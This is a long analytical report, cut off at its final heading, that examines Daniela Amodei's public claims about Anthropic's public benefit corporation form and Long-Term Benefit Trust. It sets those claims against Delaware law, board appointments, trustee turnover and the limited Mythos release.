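# Daniela Amodei's public defense of Anthropic's corporate structure: the claims and the record

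## What Daniela Amodei has said about Anthropic's structure

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of large language models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it at the beginning of 2021. One of them, Daniela Amodei, is its president, and the prospectus for its stock market listing of November 2026 names her as chairperson of the board. Her brother Dario Amodei is chief executive. She studied literature, worked as a congressional staffer, ran recruiting and later risk operations at the payments company Stripe, and became OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. In a talk, Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), she said she handles the practical, business-oriented side of the job while her brother sets the research direction. She is therefore responsible for much of the business that she says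 Anthropic keeps from overriding safety.

Her explanations rest on two features of the company. The first is its legal form as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit ..." according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

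The other feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five outsiders that elects and removes a set number of Anthropic's directors. The trustees hold no shares or other financial stake in the company and are not directors themselves.

### The interviews, 2022 to 2026

Amodei gave an early account of Anthropic's legal form in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 4, 2022), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Anthropic was then about a year old and still doing research and development. The host, Lucas Perry, asked what being a PBC meant for the company's work, investors and future. She answered that a PBC is much like a C corporation, her term for the standard kind of company. The major difference, she said, is that a PBC has "more legal protections from shareholders" if it puts its mission ahead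 of maximum returns. If profit and public benefit conflicted, she said, "it was legally in place that the latter one would win."

Perry asked Amodei to confirm that the public good could outweigh the duty to shareholders without legal repercussions. "Yeah, exactly," she said, adding that "shareholders can't come sue the company" for returns it gave up in favor of the public benefit. She gave a hypothetical example in which Anthropic designed a language model and judged its outputs unsafe. A shareholder in an ordinary corporation could object that the company was giving up money by not turning the model into a product, but as a public benefit corporation (PBC), she said, Anthropic could do more safety research first and be "quite legally protected." She added, "I'm not a lawyer but that's my understanding of the PBC."

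Later in the same conversation, she narrowed the point when Perry asked how the structure would affect the commercialization of Anthropic's research. She said that, apart from the protection she had just described, it "doesn't really have much of a bearing" on decisions about products, deployment and revenue. Dario Amodei thought the structure's legal mechanics might matter less than what it signals. He said a structure like this is a way "to explain your intention," so that investors, employees and outsiders know what to expect. His sister had said something similar about setting expectations, and reported that investors and recruits had counted the structure in the company's favor.

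On February 14, 2024, an audience member at Stanford's seminar for aspiring entrepreneurs asked Amodei what Anthropic owed its investors while it pursued safe AI. In her reply, which Stanford also released as a separate clip, Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), she said the founders had considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. They chose a PBC because it let them issue equity and sell products like "a normal company" while leaving them "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits." She said Anthropic would hold back a future model, "Claude 7," if it were unsure the model was safe, and that an ordinary corporation would run a much bigger risk in doing the same. She called this "sort of a nice protection," though "not perfect."

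At Stanford, Amodei used nearly the same example as in 2022, a withheld model and a disappointed shareholder, but she made a weaker legal claim. She had said on the podcast that the mission "would win" as a matter of law, and now said the company was "somewhat" protected. The later wording fits the definition of a PBC better, since a duty to balance several interests doesn't require that one of them prevail.

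In the same answer, she said the Trust's members are "financially disinterested, so they're not investors," and "elect a percentage of board seats," though she did not specify the percentage. She said Anthropic had selected them for their experience and influence in the public benefit sector. She then named another safeguard, Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy (she called it a Responsible Scaling Plan), which describes what the company would do if a model looked dangerous.

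Elsewhere in the talk, she argued from customer demand rather than from Anthropic's legal status under Delaware law. She said she was surprised that large, traditional businesses in insurance, healthcare and law had been among Anthropic's earliest customers, and she attributed this partly to Claude's reliability and the company's approach to training it.

Anthropic grew from about 350 employees at the time of the Stanford talk to 2,500 by January 2026. *What to know about Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei* (Hinchliffe, 2025) introduced the company to Fortune readers as an OpenAI competitor racing toward profitability. In January 2026, Amodei spoke with David Stiepleman of the investment firm Sixth Street. Neither of them mentioned the Trust in the firm's recording, *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. Stiepleman asked about the "race to the top," Anthropic's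 phrase for the hope that rivals will copy its safety practices. Amodei said that the company's guardrails "drove demand for our products in the market," because large customers cared about security and reliability, and that competitors then had to offer similar guardrails. She said that work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had spread in a similar way, with rival companies setting up teams after job candidates asked why they had none.

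In spring 2026 she returned to Stanford, this time for the business school's View From The Top series. An MBA student, Gintare Zukauskaite, asked how Anthropic managed the tension between safety and revenue. According to the transcript McDowell (2026) published in June, Amodei replied that the two "don't come into conflict as much as you would expect." Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful output. Until recently, she said, safety and commerce had been "100% in alignment." The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) described this part of her answer as pushing back on the question's premise.

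She then conceded part of the premise, saying that capabilities were advancing so fast that "the tension is about time." Anthropic, she said, needed longer to understand a new model's risks than its customers wanted to wait. Her example was Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos-class model generally because of its potential for cyberattacks. Customers who accepted the reasoning still wanted access, and she called the conversations with them uncomfortable.

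### Four claims and the pressures they address

"Commercial pressure" can mean several things in these conversations, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another. Shareholders can sue directors they accuse of neglecting returns, or vote to replace them. Whatever shareholders do, the company also has to earn revenue and keep pace with its rivals to pay for the computing power its next model requires.

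Amodei's claim about the PBC form, which she made in 2022 and again in 2024, concerns lawsuits. She hedged both times, first by saying that she was not a lawyer and then with the words "somewhat" and "not perfect." Even if she is entirely right about the law, shareholders keep their votes, so an investor who cannot win a suit over a delayed model may still help elect a board that would not delay the next one.

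Her claim that people with no financial stake choose part of the board is relevant to votes. Investors cannot fill the seats that the Trust fills, and trustees without shares gain nothing personally from an early release. How much this matters depends on how many seats the Trust fills and who can change or abolish it, and she settled neither point in her Stanford answer. In its account of the arrangement, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy." It did expect the Trust to help ensure that leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives." By that account, the Trust also has some influence on competition with rivals, though only through the directors it elects. Amodei has also presented trustees as a source of advice.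 When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust, she said in Anthropic's announcement that his judgment would improve the company's understanding of AI's effects on workers and economies.

The claim that the structure also shapes culture and everyday decisions is harder to attribute to her directly. The best evidence for it is her comment to Sixth Street that Anthropic gives candidates a culture interview, which looks partly for people who are there "because they care about the public benefit mission." Together with her 2022 remarks about expectations, this suggests a plausible mechanism: the legal form makes the company's purpose public, which attracts people who share it, and those people make the daily choices. But she also said in 2022 that the form had little bearing on product decisions, and she gives other reasons for her examples of restraint. At Stanford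 in 2024 she said that Anthropic tells some would-be customers that it can't help them yet, and gave honesty as the reason. In 2026 she attributed the decision to keep advertising out of Claude partly to how personal people's conversations with it are. If culture protects safety, it does so informally and against pressure to earn revenue, and the protection depends on whom the company hires and who stays.

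Amodei also claims that customers reward safe products. Her other claims describe protections against commercial pressure, but this one is that the pressure from revenue and rivals is weaker than people suppose, or even favors safety. The argument is strong for some kinds of safety. A hospital or an insurer suffers the consequences when a model invents a fact, so it has good reason to pay for a model that does so less often.

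The argument weakens when the harm would fall on someone other than the customer. A company that wants a powerful model for its own programmers loses little if the same model helps a stranger attack a power grid. The Mythos episode looks like an example, since the danger was to the public and, by Amodei's own account, customers wanted the model anyway. It is also unclear how much of the demand is for safety. When Stiepleman asked whether Anthropic drew an especially cautious set of clients, Amodei first cited performance, saying that the company had "arguably had the strongest models" for most of the past several years. Customers who want the best programming tool may like Claude's guardrails without choosing it for that reason.

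Her brother has described the same pressure more bluntly. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him telling the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder still. The two statements are compatible, since safety can both win customers and slow the company down, but he puts more weight on the drawbacks. Later that month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which affected one of the safeguards she had listed in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that the company dropped a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic cited a lack of regulation and competitive pressure, which legal protection from shareholder lawsuits does not relieve.

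Amodei has acknowledged how much Anthropic depends on revenue. When a student at the business school asked her about an AI bubble, she explained that companies like Anthropic must buy scarce computing power far in advance and bet that later income will cover it. She called this "a little bit harrowing" and said there would be a problem if revenue growth faltered. She also has not presented Anthropic's structure as sufficient by itself. In 2022 she said that industry's incentives differ from those of nonprofit groups and called for capable organizations outside the industry. In 2024 she told Stanford eCorner's audience that no single company should be the arbiter of what happens with AI, and in 2026 she said that sensible regulation was also necessary.

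In 2026 she made largely the same argument with a different emphasis. She still gave the founders' values as the reason for choosing a PBC and still held that safety is good business. But when Anthropic actually withheld a model, she defended the decision by appealing to the mission, telling McDowell's listeners that "it is irresponsible of us to release it" before the necessary patching was done. She did not cite protection from shareholders, which she had illustrated with just such a case in 2022 and 2024, and the people pressing for release were customers. In October, according to *Daniela Amodei*, a profile on the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI, she told Arianna Huffington that AI governance should be inclusive and not rest with a single leader. Four days later Anthropic published the prospectus for a listing that would give its seven founders together a majority of general shareholder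 votes.

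## Whether public benefit status protects a decision to put safety first

Amodei told interviewers that the PBC form shields Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the eight short sections of corporation law on which her claim depends, supports a weaker claim. Directors of a PBC may hold back a product for the public's sake, and a shareholder who sues them over it will probably lose. But the same shareholder would probably lose against an ordinary corporation too, and only shareholders can go to court to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit.

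### What the statute requires of directors

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Almost any benefit qualifies, as long as it goes to someone other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Anthropic's 2021 charter named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," according to Willison (2026), a software developer who reviewed the company's filings. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the present purpose, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. That wording covers both building advanced AI and being careful with it, so a board could cite it to justify either releasing a model or delaying one.

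Section 365 sets out the central duty, which is to balance stockholders' financial interests with those of affected people and the stated public benefit. It does not rank these interests or provide a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Amodei's 2022 statement that public benefit would legally "win" over profit therefore has no basis in the text.

Directors face a lenient standard when they strike the balance. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least one "person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning company stock is not alone a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness,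 but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

Shareholders can also vote to give up PBC status. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two-thirds of a corporation's voting stock to approve becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one. Delaware's legislature dropped that requirement in 2020, so the general rule for charter amendments now applies. The board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Anthropic's outside investors could not outvote the founders, who hold 50.1%, but the statute no longer makes a public purpose harder to remove than most other charter terms.

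### A finished model that the board withholds

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model but cannot rule out through testing that it would help an attacker disable a hospital network. The board postpones the release for six months. In the meantime, a rival launches a comparable model, customers leave, the share price falls, and a shareholder sues the directors over the lost profit.

If Anthropic were an ordinary Delaware corporation, the business judgment rule would apply to the suit. Under that rule, courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. To overcome that presumption, the shareholder would have to show more than that the delay was expensive, perhaps that the directors barely looked at the test results or had money in the rival.

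The directors would also have a good financial defense. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A board that avoids an uninsurable loss is looking after its shareholders. Amodei's claim at Stanford that an ordinary corporation would run a much bigger risk therefore seems overstated for a delay of this kind.

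A shareholder has a stronger case against an ordinary corporation if the directors admit that the delay will never pay for itself and that they chose it for people who are neither customers nor owners. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, whose controlling shareholders said they wanted to preserve its public-service culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not openly pursue a policy of not maximizing its value for stockholders.

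In a PBC, the same admission is much less damaging. Directors can write in the board minutes, and repeat in court, that they delayed the model to protect strangers, because section 365 requires them to weigh those strangers' interests. The shareholder could still argue that the board was poorly informed or that a director had a conflict of interest. A board that gave no thought to investors' interests would also be open to challenge, because it would not have balanced the competing interests.

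The PBC form, then, mostly adds the freedom to give the real reason for a decision. This matters most when the cost to shareholders is large and certain. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as such a case. He said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price. A board that delays a model seldom needs this freedom, because it can usually argue in good faith that the delay serves long-term profit.

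### Who can sue, and with how many shares

Under Section 367, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balancing duty. At an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a PBC listed on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of stock on the day they file. According to OpenCasebook, a platform for law textbooks, ordinary corporations have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf.

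Anthropic's listing lowered this barrier enormously. In February 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, a new round of investment valued the company at $380 billion. A 2% stake would then have been worth roughly $7.6 billion, which few investors could have put together. At the November offer price of $83, the $2 million alternative comes to about 24,100 shares:

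$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100

*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) gives a listing value of $1.5 trillion, 2% of which would be $30 billion, or 15,000 times the $2 million threshold. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so a hundred people with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person, would qualify. If the share price doubled, they would need only half as many shares. Amodei's 2022 remark that shareholders "can't come sue" was closer to the truth then than it is now.

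Shareholders who think Anthropic is too reckless can also sue if they meet the same threshold. An advocacy group with $2 million of stock could sue over the release of a dangerous model and argue that the board had neglected the public benefit. To sue on the company's behalf, the group would generally need to have held shares when the board made the decision. The court would apply the same lenient standard that protects a cautious board. Directors satisfy section 365 if they read the safety tests, had no conflict of interest and released the model for a reason that some sensible person would accept.

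People without shares cannot bring such a suit. Under section 365, directors do not owe someone a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A patient injured in an attack on the hospital might sue Anthropic for negligence, but not for striking the wrong balance between profit and safety.

After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned five days later, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Speaking to TIME in 2024, Israel argued for the PBC form on the grounds that shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit. He said there was "a very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model, but more testing gave safety researchers more confidence in a launch. The company did not want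 to be "railroaded" into releasing a model it was unsure about.

Yet Israel also called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate," and said he knew of no way for the public interest to sue. The duty to balance is mandatory, however, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it to investors as a requirement. The board may choose the outcome, so "flexibility" applies equally to a decision to withhold a model and a decision to release one.

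### Commercial pressure outside the courts

The pressure on Anthropic that Dario Amodei described in February 2026 was commercial, not the threat of lawsuits. Anthropic had just announced a $30 billion fundraising round. Its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, after growing about tenfold in each of the previous three years, and he spoke of trying to sustain that growth. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," he said. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that he had previously argued that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, it would lose and cease to exist as a company.

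PBC status does not protect the directors from commercial pressure. A board that delays a model may win every lawsuit and still lose customers whose payments would have funded the next model. Investors who cannot win a lawsuit can still sell their shares or decline to buy more. PBC status could even add to this pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that it might lead some investors to discount the stock, which would make raising money more expensive. That effect looks small so far, because the listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

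Some critics overstate what the law requires. Tangermann wrote that as a public company Anthropic would be beholden "first and foremost" to its shareholders. Listing does not change the directors' duty under section 365, which gives shareholders' financial interests no priority. The criticism is more plausible as a forecast of how the company will behave. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly," and asked whether competition from less guarded Chinese models would lead Anthropic to rethink its own guardrails.

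*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow frontier development on its own. If so, Anthropic has legal room to hold back but does not plan to unless its rivals do too. The limited release of its Mythos model is evidence that it will sometimes hold back alone, though an ordinary corporation could have defended that decision as a way to avoid liability.

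### What the Public Benefit Report lets outsiders judge

In place of public enforcement, Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the company's assessment of its own success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

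Anthropic does more than this minimum by publishing its report and promising a new one every year. In her foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei wrote that the company had made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." She promised "concrete proof" and said that Anthropic owed the public an honest accounting. The report closes with commentary from the Trust.

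The company assesses itself against five "pillars," which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page sets out:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice with the backing of law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These are conditions of the whole world, and Amodei acknowledged in the foreword that Anthropic controls only some of what would bring them about. Her examples are more specific. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the World Health Organization's Africa office now takes under an hour to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak, which used to take up to a day. An outsider could in principle check both. But these benefits come from people using Anthropic's product, and the company already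 has a commercial reason to want it used more.

To judge the balance, a reader would need to know about decisions where the interests conflicted, including how long the board held a model back, what revenue it expected to lose, and when it released a model despite its safety staff's doubts. Anthropic organized its assessment by pillar rather than by such decisions. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its safety research, biomedical work and discounts for nonprofits have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value," so outsiders can't tell how much profit the company gave up. The same announcement includes a clearer measure, a commitment of 5% of Anthropic's shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. However, the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns.

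Gadinis expects the listing to bring out more information, because investors will ask questions and securities law will require some of the answers. He told Ortutay that this incentive could be as powerful as other parts of the company's structure. It will probably work best for risks that could affect the share price. Tangermann quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who told The Verge that the founders and the Trust hold the governing power, and that people either trust them to weigh society's interests properly or do not.

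## What the Trust can do and whom it has put on the board

Amodei told her Stanford audience in 2024 that people with no financial stake in Anthropic elect part of its board. The Trust does have that right and can now fill four of the seven seats. But it has often left empty some of the board seats it could fill, and its trustees have no vote on what the company builds or releases.

### The right to choose directors

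When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it argued that PBC status was not enough. It said that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that this pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, so it created "a different kind of stockholder."

Anthropic amended its charter at the close of its Series C, a fundraising round in 2023, to create Class T stock. Only the Trust holds this stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors, called Class T directors. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the stock has no economic rights and no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally.

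The Trust gained its seats in stages. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a five-member board on which the Trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time or fundraising milestones, but Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic phased in the seats because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental design and thought a young company often worked best with fewer people to satisfy. The board has since grown to seven. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, on the day of the listing, that the Trust can elect and remove four of the directors.

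For one of those four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice and pass the decision to Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the prospectus.

The Trust also receives advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous October 2026 analysis of the charter then in force, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Trustees can request any information and resources they reasonably need for their work. The company may refuse some requests, for instance to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid an expense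 far out of proportion to its usefulness.

### Why trustees cannot veto a release

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic and the drafting lawyers described only a right to advance notice. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus also explicitly denies the Trust and its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic had said only that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in such matters.

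Trustees could still block a decision indirectly. Suppose they learn that managers plan to release a model the trustees consider dangerous. They can ask for the test results and argue for a delay. If the managers refuse, the trustees can appeal to the directors, and if the Class T directors side with management, the trustees can remove them and elect others. A new board majority could then order the delay or replace the chief executive.

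This would be slow, and a company can release a model in a day. The trustees would also have to find replacements willing to join a board during a dispute. The threat of removal might work faster, since a director who knows the trustees can remove them has a reason to listen early. Anthropic relied on this effect in 2023, when it wrote that accountability to the Trust would give a majority of directors the incentive to balance public benefit against stockholders' interests.

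It isn't clear that every dangerous release would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board about such a release. Anthropic's trustees also have no power comparable to that of the safety committee at the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. On paper, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets that committee halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

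### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have elected their own successors. Each serves a one-year term, so the other trustees regularly decide whether that person should stay. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. As a director, Amodei is therefore consulted on the choice of people who are supposed to check her company, though she has no vote.

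Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Some terms that would help outsiders judge that independence were still private shortly before the listing. The charter mentioned a voting agreement to which the Trust appeared to be a party, and loops pointed out that the agreement might bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways.

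"Financially disinterested" has a fairly narrow meaning. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that trustees hold no equity, take no share of its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. The restriction does not cover the directors they elect. Anthropic observed in 2023 that corporations often pay directors in stock, which ties their interests to those of other stockholders.

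The restriction also does not rule out a later job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to be hired has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning shares.

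### The trustees since 2023

The first trustees were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health and development nonprofit
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend
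- Zachary Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that ran projects in the effective altruism movement

Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The remaining three trustees ran the Trust alone until June 2025, when they were joined by Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a defense policy institute. Cuéllar and Bernanke joined in 2026.

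In October 2026 the trustees added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. By then Bahl and Robinson had also left, so Shah was the only original trustee remaining. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and one of the five seats was empty.

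### The directors

Stockholders, rather than the Trust, elected three of the seven directors. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders can now decide who fills these three seats because they hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes.

The Trust made its first appointment in May 2024, choosing Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later and is now the lead independent director. In February 2026 the board added Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who was also a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred that it was the Trust,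 because the other directors held all the seats the Trust did not control.

The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on April 14, 2026. His appointment gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the board for the first time, with four of seven seats. That majority ended on May 22, when Kreps resigned, leaving three Trust appointees and three other directors.

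The vacancy mattered because the chief executive could break a tied board vote. The charter in force in early October gave him this power if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the three Trust appointees had wanted to delay a model and the other three directors had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei could have decided the question. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, which 凤凰网 still reported as vacant in late October, five months after Kreps left.

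### Seats available and seats filled

For most of the time Amodei was explaining Anthropic's structure to interviewers, the Trust had chosen fewer directors than it had the right to choose.

| Interview | Seats the Trust could fill | Seats it had filled |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2022 | None | None |
| Stanford seminar, February 2024 | One of five | None |
| Sixth Street, January 2026 | Probably three of five | Two |
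| Stanford business school, spring 2026 | Four of seven | Four from April 14 to May 22, otherwise three |
| Arianna Huffington, October 2026 | Four of seven | Three |

The Trust did not exist in its present form in 2022. Its forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021 but was not due to elect a director until 2023. The January 2026 entry is less certain than the others. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the Trust's right to three of five seats to November 2024, but an automated check on the site could not verify the date.

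At Stanford in February 2024, Amodei correctly described the trustees' right to elect directors, but they had not yet elected anyone, and Kreps did not join the board until three months later. A listener could reasonably have concluded that directors chosen by outsiders were already on the board. By January 2026 there were two such directors, but the Amodeis and Razavi could still outvote them.

These gaps don't mean that Anthropic blocked appointments. The trustees may have had trouble finding suitable people, particularly while two of their own five places were empty, or they may have preferred to wait for a strong candidate. Whatever the reason, directors who have not been appointed cannot vote against a release, so the Trust offered less protection in practice than its rights suggested.

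### Advice and the Mythos release

Trustees also have some influence without replacing directors. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic said the Trust selects directors and advises the board and company leaders on AI's benefits and risks. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the company consulted trustees about changes to the policy and sent them reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. Trustees could object then, but the company did not need their approval.

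The clearest public example of such influence is Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos. Trustees had encouraged the company to do so, according to the 2026 Financial Times article *Anthropic's IPO set to test external trust with power over board*. Anthropic had a similar situation in mind when it created the Trust.

The trustees' influence on the decision is harder to judge. Amodei has defended it as the responsible decision. If she and her colleagues had already reached that view, the trustees were supporting managers who agreed with them. That support could still help, since executives may find it easier to resist pressure from impatient customers when respected outsiders back them. The evidence for Amodei's claim would be stronger if the trustees had talked managers out of a general release.

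The episode also did little to test the Trust's formal powers, because the trustees got the outcome they favored without having to remove or elect a director. If they oppose a release that the founders strongly want, advice may not be enough, and the board vacancy would then matter a good deal.

### Whether the appointees know enough about AI safety

After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The appointments support his view. Christiano was the only trustee from technical AI alignment research, and he left before the Trust had elected any directors. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls Anthropic's main rival. The four trustees serving when Anthropic filed its prospectus had made their careers in global health, defense policy, economics and physics. The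 Trust has chosen as directors a software executive, the co-founder of a streaming company, a finance executive and the head of a drug company.

This could matter most when the evidence about a model is ambiguous. Suppose a model passes its safety tests, but some of the company's researchers suspect the tests were too easy. A director with experience in AI safety could question the design of the tests and ask which dangerous abilities they might have missed. A director without that experience would have to rely more on the managers who want to release the model, or on whichever researchers those managers bring to the meeting.

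Amodei has made the case for several of these appointees herself. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it quoted her as saying that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. The comparison with AI is a good one in some respects, because a drug company also has to decide from incomplete tests whether a profitable product is safe enough, and a mistake can injure many people. But regulators decide whether a new medicine may go on sale, while Anthropic makes most such decisions about its models itself.

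She told Kahn that Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field." He belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. A physicist who has spent decades judging uncertain measurements may be able to recognize a weak safety test without having worked on language models.

Bernanke and Fontaine fit the reasons Anthropic originally gave for the Trust. The company's 2023 announcement compared the harm AI companies might impose on outsiders with the systemic risk from banks and the security risks from weapons manufacturers. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Fontaine runs a national security institute. People with established reputations outside the AI industry may also find it easier to say no to a powerful company.

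Anthropic employs many AI safety researchers, so the board can get technical advice from inside the company. Outside directors may be more useful for their independence and their experience of running large institutions. This is a reasonable argument for having some generalists on the board, but a weaker one for having almost only generalists. The researchers report to the managers whose decisions the board is meant to check, and directors who can't assess the research themselves may not notice when managers have softened its findings.

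The board's safety and risk committee shows both the strengths and the limits of the Trust's approach. Its members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. The Trust had apparently chosen both. Narasimhan has long experience judging whether a product is safe. Liddell's background in finance and government is more obviously useful for a stock market listing than for judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The trustees could answer much of the criticism by giving Kreps's old seat to someone who has spent a career studying that kind of risk.

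## Who can overrule the Trust

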